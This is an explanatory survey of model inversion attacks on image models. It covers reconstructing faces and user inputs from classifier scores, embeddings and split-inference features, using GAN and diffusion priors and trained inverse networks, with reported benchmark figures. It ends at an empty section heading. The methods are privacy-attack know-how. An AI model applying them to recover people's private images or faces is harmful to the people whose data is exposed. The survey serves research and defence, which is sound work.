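# Diffusion and other generative models in training-based model inversion

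## Model inversion, generative models and how reconstructions are scored

Model inversion recovers private data, or a likeness of it, from a trained machine-learning model's predictions, internal values or parameters. It matters because organisations often release a model while keeping its training data secret, and because phones and cameras can send part of a model's computation to a remote server. One common attack on image models trains a second network to reconstruct images from the model's responses. These reconstructions are blurred, so researchers have used generative models, which are networks that produce realistic new images, to sharpen them.

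Suppose a firm trains a face classifier on photographs of its thousand employees. Given a photograph, the classifier returns one score per employee, and the scores sum to one. The firm keeps the training photographs private but lets outsiders use the classifier, which is called the target model in an attack. An outsider who wants to see employee 417's face submits a grey image, notes the score for that employee, alters the image slightly so that the score rises, and repeats until the classifier assigns the image to employee 417 with near certainty. If the attack works, the final image looks like the employee. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a 2014 attack on tabular records, which inferred patients' genetic markers from a linear model for dosing the drug warfarin. A later attack applied the idea to a small face-recognition network and adjusted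 the pixels by gradient descent.

### What an attack recovers

In the example, the outsider obtains a typical image of a class, here a face with the features that distinguish employee 417 from the other 999, in a pose and lighting that may not match any real photograph. Recovering a particular training image, such as the portrait on the employee's badge, is a different and harder task. A third task is recovering an input sent to the deployed model. If a visitor submits a photograph and an eavesdropper reads the classifier's response, the eavesdropper may be able to reconstruct that photograph, even though it was never in the training data.

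Attacks on classifiers mostly recover typical images. *Model Inversion Attacks*, a survey by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), tabulates what 19 attacks on image classifiers and face-recognition models recover. Most of the entries are prototypes of a class or an identity, and none is a specific training photograph. In *SoK*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran ten reconstruction attacks, and none reproduced its training set exactly. They also measured the share of training images that were the nearest match to at least one reconstruction. For one attack that uses a generative model, this share fell from 67% with 2,000 training faces to 38% with 20,000. The drop fits their view that such attacks capture general information about the training set more than individual pictures.

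Attacks on split inference try to recover the inputs being processed. In split inference, a device runs the first layers of a network and sends the resulting features, the network's internal values at that point, to a server that runs the rest. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, give the example of a camera whose server detects objects. Anyone who can invert the features sees roughly what the camera saw, though people often assume the image is protected because it never leaves the camera. Perera and colleagues point out that the owner may also want to invert the features, for instance to check an alert. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025), which presents an attack called FIA-Flow, distinguishes classic model inversion, which uses final outputs to rebuild training data, from feature inversion, which rebuilds users' input images.

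Much of the diffusion work, especially on split inference, recovers inputs supplied at inference rather than training data. *Unlocking Visual Secrets* (2024) uses a diffusion model to reconstruct user inputs from deep features. The diffusion attacks on classifiers in Zhou and colleagues' table return typical images of a class. Neither result shows that an outsider can extract a stored photograph from a model's weights. The terminology is confusing because Zhou and colleagues define model inversion in terms of training data but also apply the name to attacks on split inference.

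### What the model exposes and what the attacker brings

The least informative response is a hard label, the name of the predicted class. With a thousand employees, a label carries at most ten bits, while a small colour photograph has nearly two hundred thousand pixel values. Confidence scores give one number per class, which also shows which other employees the face resembles. A face-recognition system may instead return an embedding, a vector designed to be close to the vectors for other photographs of the same person. Features from inside a network often contain even more information. In the networks that Perera and colleagues study, these features form a grid with several values at each position. The grid keeps the layout of the image, so values at the top left describe the top left of the picture.

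An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters, which are the most a model can expose. The attacker can use them to compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to move a given output. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the responses. Wen and colleagues mention hybrids, such as a model whose encoder answers queries over the internet while the attacker holds the classification layers that follow it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses*, also count as model inversion any attacks on the gradients that participants exchange while training a shared model. Zhou and colleagues treat those attacks as a separate subject, gradient inversion.

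Most attackers also need auxiliary data, which are public or collected images that stand in for the private ones. Wen and colleagues distinguish attackers with no data, attackers with images from a similar distribution (faces, if they know the private set contains faces) and attackers with images from the same distribution (pictures of the people in the private set). Zhou and colleagues consider a collection of faces from the internet sufficient for training an inverse network against a face classifier; the attacker does not need to know who the private individuals are.

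An attacker can submit auxiliary images to the target model to collect pairs of images and responses, or use them to teach a generative model what faces look like. The attacker can also use the class that the target model assigns to each public image as a pseudo-label, then train a generative model on the labeled images so that it learns what sort of face the classifier associates with employee 417.

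### Inversion as sampling from p(x | y)

Write x for an image and y for the response that the attacker observes, whether a label, scores, an embedding or features. Many images produce the same y, or nearly the same, so inversion has no single answer. The natural object to aim for is the probability distribution p(x | y), the distribution of images given the response. Bayes' rule splits it into two factors:

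p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x).

The factor p(y | x) measures agreement with the target model. The factor p(x) measures how plausible x is as an image, regardless of the target model, and a generative model that has learned p(x) supplies a generative prior. If the target model is deterministic and y is a label, p(y | x) is one for images that produce y and zero for all others, so p(x | y) is the prior restricted to the images that produce y. A richer response, such as features, might determine the line of a jaw but not the pattern of freckles. The jaw in a sample would then come from the private image, while the freckles would come from the prior and be invented, however convincing they looked.

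Optimisation-based inversion runs a new search for each image. The attacker looks for the candidate x̂ that minimises L(f(x̂), y) + λR(x̂), where f is the target model, L measures the mismatch between its response to x̂ and the observed response y, R penalises implausible images and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Training-based inversion does the heavy computation once. The attacker collects pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) of images and responses and trains an inverse network g to minimise the sum of ‖g(yᵢ) − xᵢ‖². The network then turns each new response into an image in a single pass, as *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) describes for networks trained on pairs of features and images. The search works best with gradients, which require white-box access, though slower versions need only queries. Training the inverse network requires only the pairs. But squared error drives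 g towards the average of all the images that fit y, which is blurred. Generative models address this by drawing one sample from p(x | y) instead of producing the average.

### Generative models

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN. It consists of two networks. The generator G turns a vector z of random numbers into an image G(z), and the discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between improving D at telling real images from generated ones and improving G at producing images that D misclassifies; Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to police and counterfeiters. In symbols, D maximises and G minimises

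V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E denotes an average, over real images in the first term and over random vectors in the second. For a fixed generator the best possible discriminator outputs p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), with p the density of real images and q that of generated ones. When the two densities coincide, the output is ½ everywhere and the generator has nothing left to gain.

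In practice, D rejects the generator's poor images so confidently early in training that the second term gives G almost no gradient, so Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that G maximise log D(G(z)) instead. The two networks also have to improve in step, because a generator that trains too long against an outdated discriminator can collapse, mapping many different vectors to the same image. GANs are attractive for inversion because a trained generator produces an image in one pass. An attacker can search over z rather than over pixels, and nearly every candidate will look like a face.

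Diffusion and flow-matching models often work on images compressed by an autoencoder. The encoder maps an image to a smaller array, the latent, and the decoder maps the latent back to an image. An encoder that shrinks each side eightfold and keeps four values per position turns a 256 × 256 colour image (196,608 numbers) into a 32 × 32 × 4 latent (4,096 numbers). Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, trained their autoencoder with a perceptual loss and a patch-based discriminator, because pixel error alone would have blurred the decoded images. They then trained diffusion models on the latents, where each evaluation takes far less computation than on pixels.

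A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In the version of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, one takes a clean image x₀, with pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and an array e of independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance one. The noised image at step t is

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · e.

The number aₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. Each step mixes in fresh noise, whose variance β rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02, and aₜ is the product of (1 − β) over the steps so far. At step 250, aₜ ≈ 0.524, so the image has weight 0.724 and the noise has weight 0.690. A pixel with value 0.6 and a noise value of −0.5 becomes 0.724 × 0.6 − 0.690 × 0.5 ≈ 0.09. By step 1,000, the image's weight is about 0.006, so almost only noise remains.

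Training draws an image, a step and some noise at random, forms xₜ, and adjusts a network ê so that it predicts the noise:

loss = E ‖e − ê(xₜ, t)‖².

Predicting the noise is equivalent to estimating the clean image, since the noising formula rearranges to x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ê) / √aₜ. If the network predicts −0.4 in the example instead of −0.5, the implied pixel value is 0.50 instead of 0.6, a tolerable error. At step 1,000, the same error in the predicted noise would be divided by a √aₜ of only 0.006, making the pixel value wrong by about 16 on a scale from −1 to 1. The sampler therefore moves from noise to image gradually. It starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise and evaluates the network again, 1,000 times in the original design. These evaluations are called sampling steps.

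An unconditional diffusion model samples from p(x). Conditioning it on y lets it sample from p(x | y). The network then takes y as an extra input, ê(xₜ, t, y), in both training and sampling. Rombach and colleagues conditioned their latent models on class labels, text and image layouts without changing the loss. In an inversion attack, the condition is the target model's output or something the attacker computes from it.

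Flow matching replaces the gradual removal of noise with motion along a path. Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, gave the method its name, and Liu, Gong and Liu (2022), in *Flow Straight and Fast*, arrived at a close relative, rectified flow. One draws a starting point z₀, for example pure noise, and a training image or latent z₁, and joins them by a straight line:

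zₜ = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · z₁, with t between 0 and 1.

(Time runs the other way here: t = 0 is the start and t = 1 is the image.) A point on this line moves with constant velocity z₁ − z₀, and a network v learns to predict that velocity from the current position and time:

loss = E ‖v(zₜ, t) − (z₁ − z₀)‖².

To make a new image, one draws a fresh z₀ and follows the predicted velocity to t = 1 in small steps, again called sampling steps.

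The lines of different training pairs cross. Suppose that two equally likely lines pass through the same point at the same time, one with velocity 1.1 and the other with −0.3. The network receives the same input for both, so it learns their average velocity, 0.4. Sampling paths therefore bend even though every training line is straight. Liu and colleagues proved that the bent paths still end in the right distribution of images if the network has learned the averages exactly. They also showed that retraining on the flow's own start and end points makes the paths straighter. This speeds up sampling, because a single step is exact on a perfectly straight path. Lipman and colleagues observed that diffusion paths curve and can overshoot the image before turning back.

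Rectified flow can also start from any distribution that can be sampled, including rough guesses at the private image, whereas a standard diffusion model starts from pure noise.

### How researchers score reconstructions

When an attack reconstructs a specific input to a model, researchers can compare the result directly with the original image, which they have even though an attacker would not. A reconstruction of a typical image of a class has no single original to be compared with, so studies of classifiers rely on collections of images and on other classifiers to score it.

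| Metric | What it computes | Better | Compares with the true image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | Squared pixel error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels | Higher | Yes, pixel by pixel |
| SSIM (structural similarity) | Agreement in brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows; 1 for identical images | Higher | Yes, window by window |
| LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) | Distance between the features that a pretrained vision network computes for two images | Lower | Yes, through features |
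| DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) | A relative of LPIPS, more tolerant of texture that differs only in its exact placement | Lower | Yes, through features |
| FID (Fréchet inception distance) | Distance between the feature statistics of two collections of images | Lower | No, only collection with collection |
| KNN distance | Average distance, usually in feature space, from a reconstruction to its K nearest reference images | Lower | No, only with the nearest references |
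| Attack accuracy | Share of reconstructions that a separate classifier assigns to the intended class or person | Higher | No |

PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(M² / MSE), where M is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and every pixel is off by 0.1, the MSE is 0.01 and the PSNR is 20 decibels. Halving the error to 0.05 adds about 6 decibels. PSNR and SSIM measure distortion, which is how far a reconstruction is from the true image. LPIPS also needs the true image but responds much more to blur. In a comparison by Perera and colleagues on features from ConvNeXt, an image-recognition network, methods labelled FIA-Align and FIA-Flow have almost the same PSNR, 21.79 and 21.86 decibels, but their LPIPS values are 0.431 and 0.201.

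FID summarises each collection by the mean m and covariance S of its features, usually from a standard network called Inception, and computes

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁^½ S₂ S₁^½)^½),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It measures perceptual quality, how realistic the images look as a group. Nothing in the formula pairs a reconstruction with its original, so handing every employee's reconstructed face to a different employee would leave the FID unchanged.

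Attack accuracy would detect that swap. The researchers train an evaluation classifier on the same people, separately from the target model, and count how often it assigns a reconstruction to the intended person. With a thousand employees, guessing would score 0.1%. The classifier must be separate because a search that raises the target model's own score can exploit quirks of that model without producing a face. Wen and colleagues showed that even a separate classifier can err, using noise-like images that it classified with confidence above 0.9.

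## Optimising each reconstruction separately

An attacker can run a separate search for each image instead of training an inverse network. The search minimises the mismatch L(f(x̂), y) plus the weighted penalty λR(x̂) for implausible images.

In a two-pixel example, the target model returns the sum of the pixels, and the attacker observes the response 1. The search starts from random values, say 0.9 and −0.3, which sum to 0.6. Both pixels affect the sum equally, so gradient descent on the squared mismatch raises both by the same amount and stops at 1.1 and −0.1. These values match the response exactly, but so does any other pair that sums to 1. Adding a smoothness prior, R = (x₁ − x₂)², moves both pixels to 0.5. If the private pixels were 0.2 and 0.8, this answer is still wrong, and the attacker can't detect the error from the response. The same problem occurs in real searches over many thousands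 of pixels, and most progress has come from better priors.

### Smoothness terms and untrained networks

Mahendran and Vedaldi used this kind of search in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014) to study what image-recognition networks retain about their inputs. They started from random noise. At each iteration they passed the current image through the network, compared its features with those of the original photograph, and used backpropagation to compute how each pixel should change to bring the two sets of features closer. They updated the image using a running average of recent gradients. After a few hundred iterations they cut the step size tenfold and continued until the search converged.

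One part of their prior kept pixel values within a normal range. The other, total variation, added up the differences between neighbouring pixels, each raised to a power β. With β = 1, a rise from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty whether it happens in one jump or in ten steps of 0.1, so abrupt changes are not discouraged, and the reconstructions contained isolated spikes. With β = 2, the single jump still adds 1, but the ten small steps add only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The spikes disappeared, but the edges of real objects blurred too, because the penalty applies to any abrupt change. Even with these priors, Mahendran and Vedaldi obtained five different images from the 1,000 numbers that one network computes just before its final probabilities, all practically equivalent to the network.

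Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Plug-In Inversion* that priors like total variation also have to be tuned separately for each network. They relied instead on a simple set of image augmentations, and the same settings worked for a wide range of classifiers.

The 2015 attack by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart also searched over pixels, with denoising and sharpening as its prior, and recovered blurred greyscale faces from small, shallow face-recognition networks. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) ran the same algorithm against three deep face classifiers, and a separate classifier assigned none of the results to the intended person. The target models classified every image as the intended person, although the images showed only meaningless patterns. Deep networks give high scores to many such patterns, and a search without a strong prior finds one long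 before it finds a face.

An untrained network can also serve as a prior. In a 2021 method by Singh and colleagues, a convolutional network with random initial weights generates the candidate image from a fixed noise input, and the search adjusts the network's weights instead of the pixels. Convolutional networks produce coherent shapes and textures more readily than pixel noise, so the architecture favours natural-looking images even without training. In *DRAG*, Lei, Chen and Chen (2025) compared this method with a total-variation search on features from CLIP, an image encoder. Using features from the third of CLIP's twelve layers, the untrained network reached an LPIPS of 0.021, against 0.091 for total variation. With features from the twelfth layer, both failed, scoring 0.602 and 0.590 respectively. Deep features leave much of the image undetermined, and neither prior contains information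 about what faces or streets look like.

### Searching a GAN's latent space

Zhang and colleagues supplied that knowledge with a GAN. Their attack, generative model inversion or GMI, first trains the GAN on public faces of people outside the private set. The training also rewards the generator for images that differ in the target model's features, because a search cannot choose between codes that all produce the same features. The attacker then freezes the generator G and looks for the code z that minimises

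−D(G(z)) − λ log f_c(G(z)),

where D is the discriminator's realism score, f_c is the probability that the target model gives to person c, and λ is 100. Each search starts from a random code and takes 1,500 gradient steps. The attack runs five such searches and keeps the result with the lowest second term.

GMI reached attack accuracies of 28%, 44% and 46% against three classifiers trained on 1,000 celebrities, where the pixel search had scored zero. Zhang and colleagues also tested a generator that produced realistic faces without using the target model. It scored zero too, so GMI's accuracy came from the classifiers and not from realism alone.

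GMI was still limited by what its public data contained. Chen, Kahla and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, attacked a classifier trained on the digits 0 to 4, using a GAN trained on 5 to 9. When reconstructing a 0, GMI tended to produce a 6. The target model had no class for 6 and confidently labelled these images 0, but a separate classifier trained on all ten digits did not. GMI's average accuracy was 8%.

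Their own attack, KED-MI, reached 68% on the same test by using the target model to help train the GAN. Its discriminator has one output for each private class and one more for fakes, and it learns to reproduce the target model's scores on public images. This pushes the generator towards the features that matter for the private classes. KED-MI also searches for the mean and spread of a distribution of codes rather than a single code, because many different photographs can show the same person. On VGG16, one of the face classifiers, the new discriminator alone raised the attack's accuracy from 21% to 35%, and the distribution alone raised it to 47%. Combining both with a term that favours images the target model classifies confidently raised it to 72%.

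KED-MI scored 72% to 81% across the three face classifiers, against 21% to 32% for GMI. These GMI figures are lower than the original ones, perhaps partly because Chen and colleagues averaged five runs while Zhang and colleagues kept the best of five. Both attacks depended heavily on well-matched public images. When the GAN was trained on other face collections, KED-MI's accuracy on VGG16 fell to 36% with one and 13% with another.

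Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network*, traced part of the remaining failure to the loss function. GMI uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the target class's probability p. Its gradient with respect to that class's logit, the raw score before conversion to a probability, is p − 1. At p = 0.5 the gradient is −0.5, and at p = 0.99 it is −0.01, fifty times weaker. The search therefore stalls once the target model is confident, even if the face still has most of the features of its random starting point. Yuan and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a max-margin loss,

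−l_c + max l_j over all j ≠ c,

where l_c is the logit of the intended class. Its gradient is −1 for the intended class and +1 for the strongest rival, however confident the target model has become.

Their attack, PLG-MI, also narrows the search. For each private person, it selects the public images that the target model scores highest for that person and pseudo-labels them as that person. It then trains a conditional GAN on these images with the label as an input, so the search for employee 417 covers only codes for faces that resemble employee 417.

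PLG-MI reached 97% to 100% on the three face classifiers, compared with 63% to 74% for KED-MI in the same tests. With public images from FaceScrub, which differs markedly from the private CelebA photographs, PLG-MI scored 55% to 68% and KED-MI 5% to 15%. With FFHQ, a third collection, PLG-MI scored 89% and 95% on two of the classifiers. For the third classifier, Yuan and colleagues report FFHQ results for both methods that are identical to their CelebA results, which looks like a copying error.

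### Reusing one generator

KED-MI and PLG-MI need a new GAN for every target model. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Plug & Play Attacks*, removed this requirement by using a publicly available StyleGAN2, a high-resolution face generator, without any changes. StyleGAN2 first converts a random code z into an intermediate code w, whose entries control separate visual features more cleanly, and the attack searches over w. It has three stages:

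1. Generate images from 2,000 random codes and, for each person, keep the 200 codes that the target model scores highest.
2. Optimise each code by gradient descent, randomly cropping the image at every step so that the score cannot depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.
3. Apply 100 stronger random crops to each finished image and keep the 50 images with the highest average scores.

The last stage deals with a problem that the GAN had not removed, which is that a classifier can give high scores to images that don't resemble the target. Struppek and colleagues show three quite different faces that a classifier assigned to the same person with scores close to 1.0, although none had that person's characteristic features. Under random crops, the average scores of these images fell to nearly zero, while good reconstructions kept their high scores.

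To keep the gradient alive, the attack uses the Poincaré distance from hyperbolic geometry:

d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²))).

Here u is the vector of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values, and v has 0.9999 for the intended class and 0 elsewhere. For example, if there are two classes with logits 20 and 5, the probability of the first class exceeds 0.999999, so cross-entropy has almost no gradient. The normalised logits are 0.8 and 0.2, which are still far from v, and the small denominator in the loss magnifies this gap.

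Struppek and colleagues compared four attacks on a classifier trained on FaceScrub, using generators trained on FFHQ. Their own method scored 88%, GMI 13% and KED-MI 6%. The fourth attack, from *Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022), scored 62%. It searches for a distribution of generator codes under an objective that balances accuracy and diversity. On another classifier, Struppek and colleagues' full method scored 94%. Accuracy fell to 76% when they replaced the Poincaré distance with cross-entropy, and to 80% when they instead skipped the final selection. Accuracy also depended on the generator. With one trained on faces from artworks, it was 73% to 80% on FaceScrub classifiers but only 31% to 40% on CelebA classifiers.

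Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *Pseudo-Private Data Guided Model Inversion Attacks* that attack accuracy declines steadily as the generator's training images become less like the private ones. They therefore run an attack, fine-tune the generator on the most convincing reconstructions, and attack again. Searches of this kind are still standard tests. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) evaluates models with Plug & Play Attacks, using 50 optimisation steps per code, and with a later method that also adjusts features inside StyleGAN2.

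### Codes that drift away from the prior

A generator learns to make realistic images from codes drawn from a particular distribution, usually a Gaussian. Gradient steps can move a code far from that distribution, where the output may be distorted or may match the observed response by accident. Attackers therefore restrict the search, as GMI does with its discriminator term. When Struppek and colleagues added a similar term to their attack, accuracy fell from 94% to 79%. They argue that a discriminator keeps images close to the generator's training data and therefore away from the private data. According to Zhou and colleagues, the MIRROR attack clips codes to a region where StyleGAN produces natural images.

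The problem is worse in split inference, where the features describe a specific photograph and the generator has to reproduce its details. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *GAN You See Me?*, introduced GLASS, which searches StyleGAN2's codes for an image whose features match the intercepted ones. It first optimises the random code z, with a penalty for departing from the Gaussian. It then converts the result into a more flexible style code and refines that without the penalty, so the search gets this extra freedom only once it is near a plausible image. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* goes further by optimising features inside the generator in stages, limiting their size to keep the images realistic.

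GLASS reconstructs faces well when its generator was trained on faces. With more varied photographs, Lei and colleagues found visible artefacts in reconstructions from deep layers, even though the generator was trained on ImageNet, the dataset the test images came from.

### DRAG: guiding a diffusion model

Lei and colleagues' attack, DRAG, replaces the GAN with Stable Diffusion v1.5, a latent diffusion model trained on a broad range of images. It targets split inference. The attacker is a server that follows the protocol but tries to reconstruct its users' images, and it has the parameters of the layers on the device. That access is realistic when the device runs an encoder such as CLIP or DINOv2, whose weights anyone can download.

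DRAG starts from a latent of pure noise. At each iteration, it uses Stable Diffusion's noise prediction to estimate the clean latent in one step and decodes the estimate into an image. It uses the clean estimate because encoders learn from clean images and respond unreliably to noisy ones. DRAG then passes the image through the device's layers and compares the resulting features with the intercepted ones, patch by patch. Finally, it backpropagates through all these steps to work out how to change the latent so that the features match better.

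A large change could push the latent outside the range that the diffusion model can denoise. DRAG therefore limits the gradient's size, smooths it over iterations and mixes it into the fresh noise that the sampler already adds. The weights are 0.2 for the gradient and 0.8 for the noise. DRAG then rescales the mixture to the length that pure Gaussian noise would have, so the next latent still resembles an ordinary noisy latent. One correction at each noise level is too few, so DRAG adds a little noise to return to the previous level and corrects the latent again. It does this 16 times at each of 250 levels, for a total of 4,000 iterations.

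Lei and colleagues tested the attack on 30 photographs, ten each from collections of everyday scenes, faces and ImageNet objects. The table gives their LPIPS scores (lower is better) for CLIP's vision transformer.

| Search | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels with total variation | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.261 | 0.513 | 0.590 |
| Untrained network | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.078 | 0.214 | 0.602 |
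| GLASS | 0.147 | 0.056 | 0.135 | 0.431 | 0.579 |
| DRAG | 0.049 | 0.037 | 0.047 | 0.097 | 0.186 |

At the first two split points, the untrained network beats DRAG. The features there still determine almost every detail, so a learned prior adds little, and Stable Diffusion's autoencoder probably loses some fine detail. DRAG leads from layer 6 onwards, and by layer 12 its score is less than a third of any other method's. The pattern also holds for DINOv2, where DRAG scores 0.144 at the last layer and the next best method, GLASS, scores 0.408. On a convolutional version of CLIP the margin is smaller, with DRAG at 0.223 and the untrained network at 0.341. The comparison uses only thirty images, but the gaps at the deepest layers are wide and appear in all three encoders.

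DRAG's performance depends heavily on the diffusion model's training data. Lei and colleagues repeated the CLIP test with a diffusion model trained only on bedrooms. DRAG still had the best score at layer 12, but that score worsened from 0.186 to 0.494, and the untrained network did better at layers 3, 6 and 9. They present the result as evidence of robustness, but it also shows that much of DRAG's advantage comes from Stable Diffusion's broad training. With Stable Diffusion as its prior, DRAG could also reconstruct aerial photographs.

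### DiffMI: matching a face embedding

DiffMI applies latent search to face recognition, where the attacker holds an embedding, perhaps from a stolen database, and wants to reconstruct the face. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced it as *DiffUMI*. (Diff-MI, with a hyphen, is a different attack, which trains a diffusion model for each target classifier.) DiffMI uses a fixed diffusion model that turns noise into portraits of 256 × 256 pixels. It searches over the initial noise, an array of 196,608 numbers, to maximise the cosine similarity between the reconstruction's embedding and the one the attacker holds.

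Applying a standard gradient attack to this noise fails because the diffusion model is so sensitive to changes in its input that the search produces artefacts that raise the similarity without recovering the face. DiffMI avoids most of these artefacts through its choice of starting points. It prepares a stock of noise arrays once, keeping only those that pass a statistical test for Gaussian noise and yield an image in which a face detector finds a face. For each stolen embedding, it picks the arrays whose images are most similar, then refines them in order of rank with small, bounded changes. It can stop early once the similarity is high enough.

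As with attack accuracy, the evaluation uses models other than the target. In the stricter of its two tests, the reconstruction must match photographs of the same person other than the one used to produce the embedding. DiffMI passed this test for 94.72% of faces from one dataset when the target was ArcFace, a standard recognition model. Against two models designed to resist inversion, its success rates over two datasets ranged from 84.42% to 92.87%. These figures measure how often the reconstructions preserve a person's identity. Wang and colleagues do not aim to recover the original photograph, so the pose, lighting and background may differ.

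### Gradients and repeated steps

Nearly all of these searches need white-box access to compute gradients, but DiffMI has a version that only queries the model, and Zhou and colleagues describe two other query-only methods that search a GAN's codes. MIRROR improves the codes with a genetic algorithm guided by confidence scores. BREP-MI needs only hard labels. It tests points on a sphere around the current code and uses the changes in label to move away from the boundary with other classes. Because they have weaker access, both methods need many more queries.

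These methods also have to repeat the optimisation for each reconstruction, so a second photograph takes as long as the first. GMI takes 7,500 gradient steps for one person, counting all five starts. In Lei and colleagues' comparison, GLASS ran for 20,000 iterations, and DRAG ran for 4,000 in about 33 minutes.

Lei and colleagues also tested DRAG++, a hybrid that borrows from training-based inversion. An inverse network makes a rough reconstruction from the features, then DRAG adds noise to it and refines it over only the last 30% of the noise levels. At CLIP's layer 12, DRAG++ lowered the LPIPS to 0.169, from 0.186 for DRAG. The inverse network alone scored 0.362, but it had the best structural similarity of the three (0.744, against 0.726 for DRAG++ and 0.674 for DRAG) and needed only a single pass.

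## Training one network to invert the model

An inverse network replaces these repeated searches with a single pass.

### The procedure

Suppose an outsider obtains the scores that the thousand-employee classifier gave to a visitor's photograph, and wants to see the photograph. The attack takes four steps:

1. Collect auxiliary images, for example faces from the internet.
2. Submit each image xᵢ to the target model and store it together with the response yᵢ.
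3. Train the inverse network g, often called a decoder, on these pairs by minimising squared error.
4. Feed the visitor's scores to g.

The model might give a stranger's face a score of 0.3 for employee 12 and 0.2 for employee 88. From many such faces, g learns how these scores relate to the shape and shading of a face.

In 2014, Mahendran and Vedaldi mentioned earlier proposals to train a second network as the inverse of the first, which is difficult because the inverse is usually not unique. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, made the method work on AlexNet, a large image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. They trained a separate inverse network for each layer. The one for the last layer takes 1,000 numbers, passes them through three fully connected layers and arranges the result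 as a 4 × 4 grid with 256 values at each position. Five up-convolutional layers then enlarge the grid to an image of 128 × 128 pixels. Each layer spreads the values over a grid twice as wide and twice as high, fills the gaps with zeros and applies a convolution. A reconstruction took about 5 milliseconds, compared with 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search.

From AlexNet's upper layers, the search produced fairly sharp images with objects in the wrong colours and positions. The inverse network's images were blurry but had the right colours and roughly the right layout, even from the last layer. The search only has to match the features, whereas the inverse network is trained to reduce the error in the image itself.

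### Attacks on classifiers

Dosovitskiy and Brox were studying what AlexNet retains about its input, so they were able to train their network on ImageNet, the dataset AlexNet was trained on. An attacker doesn't have the private training images, but *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (Yang, Chang and Liang, 2019) showed that an attacker can train on public images of the same general kind instead.

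Their main target was a classifier for the 530 people in FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained it on 80% of the 48,579 images they could download, reduced to 64 × 64 greyscale pixels, and it classified 85.7% of the rest correctly. The auxiliary images came from CelebA, another celebrity collection. Yang and colleagues removed the 296 people who also appear in FaceScrub, which left 195,727 images of 9,881 people.

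With all 530 scores as input, the inverse network produced recognisable faces, both for photographs from the classifier's training set and for new ones. The attacker needs the scores for each photograph, so the attack doesn't extract stored pictures from the classifier. When Yang and colleagues instead trained the inverse network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the reconstructions were poor. However, the auxiliary images don't have to contain the classes being reconstructed. In a test on handwritten digits, an inverse network trained on only five of the ten digits reconstructed the other five fairly well.

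Most of the 530 scores are close to zero, so the differences between them are tiny. Yang and colleagues therefore gave the network the logarithms of the scores plus a constant, which undoes most of this compression. For example, scores of 0.001 and 0.0001 differ by only 0.0009, but their natural logarithms differ by 2.3.

Many services return only the top few scores, and users may share only those. Yang and colleagues represent this by truncation, which keeps the m largest scores and sets the others to zero. With m = 2,

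(0.6, 0.05, 0.06, 0.2, 0.09) becomes (0.6, 0, 0, 0.2, 0).

An inverse network trained on full vectors produces meaningless output when m is small, because its training data contained no inputs with so many zeros. Truncating the auxiliary responses in the same way before training fixes this. Yang and colleagues tested m = 10, 50, 100 and 530 on the face classifier, and the network trained on truncated responses produced recognisable faces at every setting.

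This result complicates Dosovitskiy and Brox's earlier conclusion that the small values among AlexNet's 1,000 final values carry most of the information about the image. They had reconstructed images from only the five largest values, and then from all except those five, and found that the reconstructions depended mostly on the small values. But their inverse network had trained only on full vectors, so some of the damage from deleting 995 values may have come from the unfamiliar input, not from missing information.

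Truncation with m = 1 lets an attacker reconstruct a representative face for each class. The attacker trains the inverse network on only the top class and its score, then gives it a vector with 1 for the target person and 0 for everyone else. On the FaceScrub classifier, this produced a clear frontal face for each person, while Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart's pixel search again produced meaningless patterns.

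### Attacks on split inference

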